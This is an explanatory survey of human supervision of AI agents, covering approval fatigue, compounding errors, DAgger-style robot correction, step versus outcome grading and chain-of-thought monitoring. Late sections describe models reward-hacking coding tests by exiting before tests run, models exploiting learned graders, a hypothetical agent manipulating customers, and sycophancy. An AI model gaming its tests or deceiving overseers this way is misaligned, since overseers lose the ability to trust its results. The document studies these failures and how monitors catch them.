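# Human supervision and full autonomy for AI agents: whether visible steps and checkpoints catch rare errors

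## What it means to supervise an agent, and why rare situations are a problem

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, in software or in the physical world. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can search for flights, fill in forms, run code or move a robot arm, and it decides most of the steps itself. Human oversight of agents means that people approve, watch, correct or stop those steps. Developers and regulators rely on it largely to catch errors that remain after training and testing, many of which arise in situations so rare that nobody thought to test them.

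### One trip under three kinds of supervision

Suppose a woman in Los Angeles asks an agent to book her trip to a conference in Auckland. The job takes about ten steps: read her request and calendar, search for flights, pick one, pay for it, search for hotels, reserve a room, book a ride from the airport, reserve a table for dinner, fill in the calendar, and send a summary. An *intermediate step* is anything the agent does or writes between receiving the task and finishing it, including its plans and reasoning. The *trace* is the record of those steps that a reviewer sees.

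Her flight leaves on Thursday night, crosses the date line and lands on Saturday morning. The agent reserves a non-refundable room from Friday. It then books the ride and the dinner for Friday, because it takes both dates from the hotel reservation.

If the agent needs her approval at every step, it shows her the hotel, price and dates before paying for the room. If she notices the mistake, she can refuse. But if this is her sixth approval in four minutes, she might click "approve" without comparing the dates. In a *human in the loop* arrangement like this one, the agent cannot go past certain points until a person approves or corrects it. A *checkpoint* is any point where the agent stops for a check by a person or an automated system, and the *oversight frequency* is the number of checkpoints for a given number of steps.

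With a *human on the loop*, the agent proceeds by itself while she watches and can interrupt. The room booking goes through unless she happens to be reading at that moment. If she notices a minute later, she has lost the money for the room but can still save the ride and the dinner. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes a Salesforce customer service product that works this way. Supervisors read live transcripts of an agent's chats and hand a customer to a human colleague when they see fit.

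Under *full autonomy*, nobody approves or watches the agent's steps, though someone may inspect the result. The user may spot the wrong date when she reads the summary, or she may not find out until she is at the reception desk on Saturday.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that distinguishes two kinds of human supervision. A person in the loop is part of the process, which produces nothing without their contribution, while a person on the loop is outside the process and can prevent, change or override its output. Real products mix the two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.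 The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also mixed approaches, setting limits in advance, following the work live or reviewing it afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and how rushed they were.

### Why training and tests miss rare situations

The date-line flight is an *edge case*, a rare situation that seldom or never appears in the training data and tests. A related problem is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those that arise in use.

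Tests can miss rare situations partly because data are finite. If one booking in 10,000 contains a particular trap, a test of 1,000 bookings has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, while an agent that handles a million bookings will meet it about 100 times. Even an agent that passes all 1,000 tests could have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and that bound assumes that the tests resemble real use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers.

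Test environments are also tidier than the real world. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that a well-known evaluation by the research group METR measures what a model can do in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from public collections of question-answering and programming tasks. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or outside system. We can learn little from such collections about what happens after an agent makes a mistake in an outside system, such as paying the wrong hotel.

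The grader, the program that scores the test, checks only what its makers wrote it to check. A grader for the Auckland trip might confirm that a flight, a room and a dinner exist and fit the budget, and still pass the Friday reservation. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent software tasks, the grader checks the last result and any earlier results that later ones depend on, so an agent can pass without getting every intermediate result right. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs in one collection, a content filter had crashed the agent system and the test script had then printed a final answer that no agent produced. The people who labeled the collection blamed one of the agents every time.

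Better tests shrink these gaps. The date-line trap, for example, is easy to test for once somebody reports it. The remaining gaps come from traps that nobody has reported yet.

### How small error rates add up

Long tasks give rare errors more chances to occur. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps in a row all succeed is *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
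|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the same relation to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to a chosen rate *s*. This length is *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the reliability per step. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without a fault, and at 99.9% the figure rises to about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single-step test therefore lets an agent finish tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

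The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that one error ruins the task because the agent never repairs it. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, labelled each step of agents' runs as correct or incorrect and found that errors cluster. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through its screen, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In a simple two-state chain based on the software figures, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong, but a 30-step run that starts well has about a 40% chance of containing no errors. If the same share of errors fell at random, that chance would be only 23%, so clustering leaves more runs free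 of errors and concentrates the errors in the rest.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, the model that treats errors as independent greatly underestimates an agent's success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts about 35% success over a chain of 20, but it achieved 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the selective grading and some from real competence, in unknown proportions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The table is useful for intuition but not for forecasting how a particular agent will perform. For supervision, the way errors cluster matters more than the exact percentages, because a person who catches the first error may prevent several more.

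### What has to happen before a person prevents an error

A person prevents an agent's error only if the error is visible in what the person gets to see, and the person looks, recognises it as an error, and still has time to stop it. These four conditions are a way to sort evidence from very different fields and do not come from any one study. Their probabilities multiply, as they do across the agent's own steps. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the person prevents about 66% of errors.

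Seeing every action an agent takes may not be enough to judge those actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action itself. For example, "Reserve room, check-in Friday" looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the arrival date. That information is often elsewhere in the trace. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something before the failure already contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general, because runs in which an agent used it and recovered would not be among the failures. A language model also annotated the runs, and no human has yet checked its reliability. The 72% does suggest that the trace often contains evidence a supervisor could use.

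People who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, along with several AI companies, call this approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers of permission systems that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

A person can look at an error and still not recognise it, either because they lack the knowledge or because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The annotator in the study by Wang and colleagues judged that human review would have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs, and that an independent automated judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused would have reached it in 70. These figures are estimates, since nobody reran the agents with a reviewer in place.

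When an agent acts faster than a person can read, the person has little time to check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that most agents pause only when they cannot continue without a password or card number, so a pause doesn't show whether the work so far is correct. In their first study, which included a travel-booking task, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check even though they could take control.

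The *catch rate* is the share of errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It excludes errors that never reach the reviewer, so many errors can get through even when the catch rate is high. More checkpoints should make more errors visible in time, but they may also make people look less carefully at each checkpoint. The common advice to keep a human in the loop therefore combines three claims that need separate evidence: that human review finds errors, that seeing the intermediate steps helps reviewers find more, and that more frequent checks help them find more still.

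### The dispute over how much to supervise

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, 2025) makes the best-known case against removing people. It describes five levels of agent, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. It then examines how fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as the level rises. Mitchell et al. conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because actions that look safe individually can be harmful in combination, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset these risks. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could offset human error or help solve global problems, but Mitchell et al. argue that people should keep some control even then. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers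 reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

They call an agent "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints. The trip-booking agent has a fixed set of tools, so it would not qualify even if nobody watched it. Their argument is based on a review of values and products, and it includes no measured error rates for supervised and unsupervised agents. The missile alarm shows that human checking can work when people have independent evidence and the time to compare it, but not how often people catch an error when they have neither.

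Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, holds that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It argues that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, and cites its own users, who tend to move from approving actions towards interrupting them as they gain experience. This evidence comes from a company with a product to sell, and it shows how people supervise but not how many errors they miss. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. It is hard to know which actions those are, and an ordinary hotel reservation would probably not be counted among them.

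Mitchell and Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, have since complicated their own side of the argument by contending, with Passi, that long use of automation wears down the skill and attention that supervision needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They still want people involved, but with support such as enforced breaks, batch reviews of related actions, and deliberately planted errors to test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. This duty was postponed in 2026 and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

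## Robots corrected by people while they work

The clearest formal argument for supervising an agent during its own runs comes from robotics, where people correct robots mainly to train them. Many robots learn by *imitation learning*, in which a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a program learns to predict the person's next action from camera and sensor data. The learned rule for choosing actions is the robot's *policy*. In the simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, developers train the policy once on a fixed set of recordings.

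Skilled demonstrators rarely get into difficulty, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. Suppose a policy has learned to drive from someone who always keeps to the middle of the lane. If it steers a little too far left, the car ends up near the edge of the road, where the demonstrator never went. The policy has no example to copy there, so it is more likely to err again and drift further. The robot has caused its own distribution shift, and its errors compound. More recordings of good driving do not help much, because they all show the middle of the lane.

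### How DAgger collects the missing examples

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get and propose a remedy. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a task of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let π be the learner's policy and π* the expert's. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, then

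*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* arises because the learner can make its first error at any of *T* steps, and the other because that error can spoil all the steps that follow. The bound is tight, meaning that quadratic growth does occur on some tasks.

The remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and let it make its mistakes.
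3. Ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert now labels the edge of the road as well as the middle, because the learner keeps ending up there. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that some policy in the sequence satisfies

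*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π*) + *uT*ε + *O*(1).

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the successive learners reached. It may be higher than the ε in the first bound because those states are more varied. The last term does not grow with *T*. The most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, if the expert takes over immediately, is *u*. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the total cost grows roughly in proportion to *T*. But *u* can be as large as *T* when the error is irreversible, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation. Correction during training should therefore help most with mistakes that somebody can still put right.

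With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100. Each step costs at most 1, so the total could never exceed 100 anyway, and the bound excludes no possible outcome. With *u* = 1, the main term of the DAgger bound is 1. Both figures are upper limits, and the extra cost on a typical task may be much lower than the first. Ross and colleagues also cite an exact result for a sequence in which each prediction uses the one before. The formula fits a learner that stays wrong after one error until a second error happens to cancel it, and gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors at the same rate were unrelated.

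The theory assumes that the training method does nearly as well over many rounds as the best fixed policy would have done, that the number of rounds grows roughly with *uT*, and that some available policy can match the expert on the states the learner visits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that these assumptions do not guarantee good performance from limited data. Ross and colleagues give a version for limited data, but the number of rounds it requires grows with the square of *uT*.

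The experiments fit the theory. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, a person supplied the correct steering and the researchers measured how often the kart fell off. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. DAgger also did better in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert it learned from always jumped well before reaching them. The gain was much smaller for reading handwritten words letter by letter, with accuracy rising from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, an error changes only one part of the next input, the previous letter, so the learner never strays far from its training data.

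### Who decides when to step in

DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to give the right steering angle while, in effect, somebody else is driving. If the method hands control back and forth at random, the wheel seems to lag and people overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to take control. The driver acts as a human on the loop, watching the car, taking the wheel when it enters a situation that looks unsafe, and returning control once it is safe again. Only these recoveries enter the training data.

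Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In a small comparison, the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that there is too little road data for statistical confidence, though HG-DAgger also did better in simulation. The car needed fewer corrections in the final round of training because it now avoided the unsafe situations without help. But somebody has to watch all the time, and the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

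A robot can instead stop and request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot do this when a state is *novel* or *risky*. A state is novel if several policies trained on different samples of the data output very different actions. It is risky if a separate model estimates that the robot has a low chance of finishing the task from there. A familiar state can also be risky, as when a ring is wedged against the peg it should slide over. The supervisor sets a budget for help requests, and the program adjusts the novelty and risk thresholds to fit it.

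Hoque and colleagues compared this method with others on a simulated task of picking up a ring and threading it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's. LazyDAgger does the same but makes each intervention longer. The behavioural cloning policy received extra demonstrations to give it about as much human data as the others.

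| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per training run | Human actions per training run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | nobody | none | none | 24/100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

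The robot that interrupted most often learned no more than one that never interrupted. ThriftyDAgger learned the most and interrupted the least of the methods that did interrupt, but it kept the person at the controls for longer, with about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger. The intervention counts cover only successful runs, but the results in the table are still evidence against the idea that more frequent checks are better in themselves. Their placement seems to matter more, and removing either the novelty test or the risk test cut ThriftyDAgger's success to 49 in 100.

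The last column covers errors caught in use, after training. A policy that failed 43 times in 100 on its own completed all 20 runs when a person could step in. With so few runs, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

A person who supervises several robots has less attention for each one. In a study with ten participants, each supervised three simulated robots and, when the method allowed it, played a memory game between the robots' requests for help. The robots finished an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions under ThriftyDAgger, and 3.0 tasks with 22.1 interventions under SafeDAgger. They finished 5.1 tasks under HG-DAgger, which left participants to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. Researchers are still working on when a robot should ask for help. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) treats the timing of a request as a choice about which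 corrective examples to collect.

### Corrections combined with trial and error

All these methods copy the person, so the person's habits limit them. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot instead tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and shifts towards the actions that earned the reward. This is slow on a real robot, so many recent systems use human corrections to speed it up.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations for most tasks. A program trained on examples of success and failure supplies the reward. While the robot practises, an operator can take over with a 3D mouse to correct it, often at first and less as it improves. On each of twelve assembly and handling tasks, the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials,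 mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7% across the twelve tasks. For two tasks, these policies were trained without corrections. For the other ten, they were trained with HG-DAgger, using a matched number of runs and similar amounts of correction, and averaged 54.2%.

For three tasks, Luo and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning without corrections, which allows a rough separation of the two ingredients:

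| Task | Copying 200 demonstrations | Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | Reinforcement learning, no corrections | Reinforcement learning with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 12% | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 35% | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | not tested | 100% | 100% |

The amounts of human data differ between columns. The version without corrections had about ten times the usual number of demonstrations but still never completed the dashboard task. A robot that is rewarded only for complete success learns very little until it succeeds, and the corrections presumably helped it reach that point. The robot needed no corrections to learn flipping or to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. In the Jenga task, live correction was impractical, and the robot reached 100% success from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

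The operators' workload also fell. In the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of time under human control dropped to zero by the end of training, whereas with HG-DAgger it did not fall consistently. They found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robots explore. Long interventions that took the robot all the way to success could destabilise training, because the program then overestimated how good the robot's position had been.

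*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar mixture to a much larger model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A second model estimates how far each moment is from success, and training uses those estimates to mark actions as better or worse, except that human corrections always count as better. Adding data from the robot's own runs more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for varied laundry and espresso making, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

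Some of that improvement came without any corrections. Two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts raised successes per hour by about 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, raised the success rate to 97%. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human intervention in each round, and its output doubled after the second round. Nobody ran the box task without the interventions, so their share of that gain is unknown. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and get the robot past obstacles to exploration. They doubt that corrections can improve finer qualities such as speed, because taking over disrupts the run and even experts do it inconsistently.

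Work from 2026 examines that inconsistency more closely. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people correcting humanoid robots are often hesitant or wrong, because the robots are hard to control remotely, and that a robot copying them can learn the same faults. *BEE* (2026) has the strongest recent result. Its model learns how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent people are along each dimension of it. The policy stays close to the human corrections where they agree and has more freedom where they vary. On three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of practice data. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks. This comparison covers whole methods, so it supports using corrections selectively but doesn't show how much of the success is due to the corrections.

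The same difficulty affects *IG-RFT* (2026). The success rate on four long tasks was 18.8% after imitation, 40.0% with reinforcement learning on stored data, and 85.0% for the full system, which added live practice and human help together.

### Whether robots could practise without people

If DAgger helps because it takes the robot into states that the demonstrations missed, the robot might also reach those states by itself, in simulation or through unsupervised practice. The collar and Jenga results show that it sometimes can. In the *Super Mario* experiment, even the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of each move. Demonstrators can also cover some of the missed states in advance. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) builds on earlier work that adds noise to demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors.

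*UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that developers can automate much of the moment-to-moment correction. Its model detects when practice has become unproductive and steers the robot back towards more promising states. Success rose by 8.6% over earlier methods with human help, while human interventions fell by 57%. The dashboard is the best counterexample, since reinforcement learning without corrections failed there completely. The robot needed help to explore, but that help need not come from a person.

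Deciding what counts as success is harder to hand over to a robot. In the collar experiment, nobody corrected the robot's movements, but people decided that a shirt with its collar facing down was a failure, and they labelled the outcomes. Without those judgements, practice could have made the robot very good at folding shirts the wrong way. Physical Intelligence's robots also relied on people to reset the scene between attempts.

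Very rare situations are difficult for both approaches. DAgger is good at finding states that are rare in the demonstrations but that the learner's own errors produce regularly. A fault in the cardboard that affects one box in 10,000 would probably not turn up in a round of 960 attempts, whether or not anyone is watching, and a test of ordinary size would miss it too. A simulator can run far more attempts and produce that fault as often as its designers like, if they know about it and can model how the cardboard behaves.

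## Checking a model's reasoning step by step during training

Researchers have tried something similar to DAgger's expert corrections with language models. When a model writes out its solution to a problem, a person can mark each step right or wrong. *Step grading* uses these marks to train a model or to choose among its solutions, while *outcome grading* uses only the final answer. Research papers usually call these process supervision and outcome supervision.

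### How two errors can earn full marks

Suppose a model has to work out the price of a hotel room from Saturday to Tuesday, at $120 a night. It writes:

1. Saturday, Sunday, Monday and Tuesday make 4 nights.
2. 4 × $120 = $360.
3. The room costs $360.

The first step is wrong because the guest stays only three nights, not four. The second is also wrong because 4 × 120 is 480, not 360. The errors cancel out, so the final price of $360 is correct. An outcome grader gives this solution full marks, while a step grader rejects it at the first step.

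Rewarding a solution during training makes every step in it more likely, including the mistake of counting the day of departure as a night. If the model repeats that mistake but multiplies correctly, its price will be $120 too high.

Outcome grading takes much less work than step grading because a program can compare a number with an answer key, while step grading needs a person or another model that can evaluate every line. Outcome grading also leaves the model free to find methods that no person would have taught it.

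### Two experiments with human step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They counted wrong final answers and right answers whose written solution contained at least one wrong step. An answer key cannot reveal the second kind of error. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but its solution included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

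Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right answer without undoing it. Earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

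They then trained a language model, the step grader, to predict these labels. An outcome grader worked in the same way but learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer. For each test problem, the solver wrote 96 solutions, and the system submitted one.

| Training of the solver | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
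| Rewards for right answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column is a share of the problems with right answers. The first two systems are about equally good when judged by final answers, but the first gave a right answer with a faulty solution on about 15% of all problems, and the second on about 9%.

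The human step labels explain only a small part of the low figures at the bottom of the table. Copying human solutions already helped a lot, and so did the outcome grader, which was trained without step labels. The outcome grader's judgements of individual steps agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. Replacing the outcome grader with the step grader reduced faulty solutions only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

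They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers. In other kinds of work, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an agent raises customers' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

In early experiments, using the grader to choose after every step instead of once among whole solutions raised final-answer errors by one to two percentage points. This is slight evidence against checking as often as possible, although the checker was a program. More usefully, final-answer errors fell from 14.1% to 2.7% when the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest step-grader scores. If such scores stayed reliable in rare situations, an agent could use them to decide which work to pass to a person.

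OpenAI repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models built from GPT-4, harder mathematics problems, and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose work quality dropped too far. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly recommend planting errors for people who supervise agents. The labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, and in most of the work they stopped at the first wrong step.

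Labelling random solutions would have wasted much of this effort on obvious errors, so over ten rounds Lightman and colleagues showed the labellers solutions that the current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. After each round they retrained the grader and used it to find new examples, so the new labels covered its current mistakes, as DAgger's labels cover the robot's. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

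The finished grader estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Multiplying the scores of five steps at 0.98 each gives a solution score of 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the step grader picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome grader and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The step grader kept its advantage under a modest distribution shift. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

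In the main comparison, the outcome grader had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions than the step grader. To compare the two kinds of label fairly, Lightman and colleagues used the large step grader to label training data for small graders that differed only in the kind of label they learned from. The small graders trained on step labels did better at every data size. The same experiment suggested that a little step grading gives results similar to a lot of outcome grading, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the fact that they show where an error is. A wrong final answer shows only that the solution contains a mistake somewhere, and on hard problems most solutions do.

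The solver itself wasn't trained on these step grades. Solutions were scored only on their final answers, so a chosen solution with two errors that cancelled out would still have passed. The study is good evidence that human judgements about steps can produce a better automated judge, but it doesn't measure how many errors the labellers missed.

### Why developers returned to grading outcomes

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported large gains from outcome grading. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that earned rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against test cases. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

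For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training method compared them with one another. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* was

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the $360 hotel solution were one of the four right attempts, its two wrong steps would get as much credit as the sound steps in the other three.

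Guo and colleagues tried step rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, where a model may drop one approach and start another. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps as training scales up. Third, a learned grader leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to produce whatever scores well instead of solving the problem. Retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates training.

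They stress that their failure does not prove that step rewards cannot work. They also found step graders good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. The two papers are compatible because a grader can reliably pick from a fixed set of solutions but still fail when a model learns, over thousands of training rounds, what the grader rewards.

Outcome grading left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed several languages in one solution. For the next model, R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to the target language, which slightly lowered performance. They also judged an answer's helpfulness only from its final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged its harmlessness from both the reasoning and the summary.

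The developers of GLM-4.5, an earlier Chinese model, also used outcome grading to train its agents, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Research on step grading has continued, but the method still has its old problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic faults in a learned step grader without reasoning any better.

An agent's steps are even harder to grade. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so graders have to estimate it from how the task ends. The paper describes recent work that trains step graders with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Its own method replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each step against declared rules about the types of data involved. The program could reject a check-in date of 31 February, but it could reject the Auckland agent's Friday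 reservation only if a rule connected the room to the flight.

### Reading the reasoning instead of rewarding it

Developers can also read the reasoning for signs of trouble without rewarding or penalising it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, tested this at OpenAI on a model that was learning to write code. The model earned rewards when its code passed automated tests, and it learned to pass them without solving the tasks, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. A weaker model, GPT-4o, served as the *monitor* and looked for such behaviour. It caught about 95% of the runs that used either of two widespread tricks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, compared with about 60% when it saw only the actions.

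This is some of the clearest evidence that visible steps help a reviewer, at least when the reviewer is a model. The tests missed the cheating in these runs and rewarded it. Reading the reasoning helps partly because strange code can be an honest mistake or a deliberate shortcut, and the model being trained often writes down which it is.

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI later tried to measure how informative reasoning is across many situations. The paper defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict some property of interest in an agent's behaviour, and uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and test whether the monitor can identify the one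 the model took. The rest ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than watching only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. But results varied between tasks, and monitorability was very low in one evaluation of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

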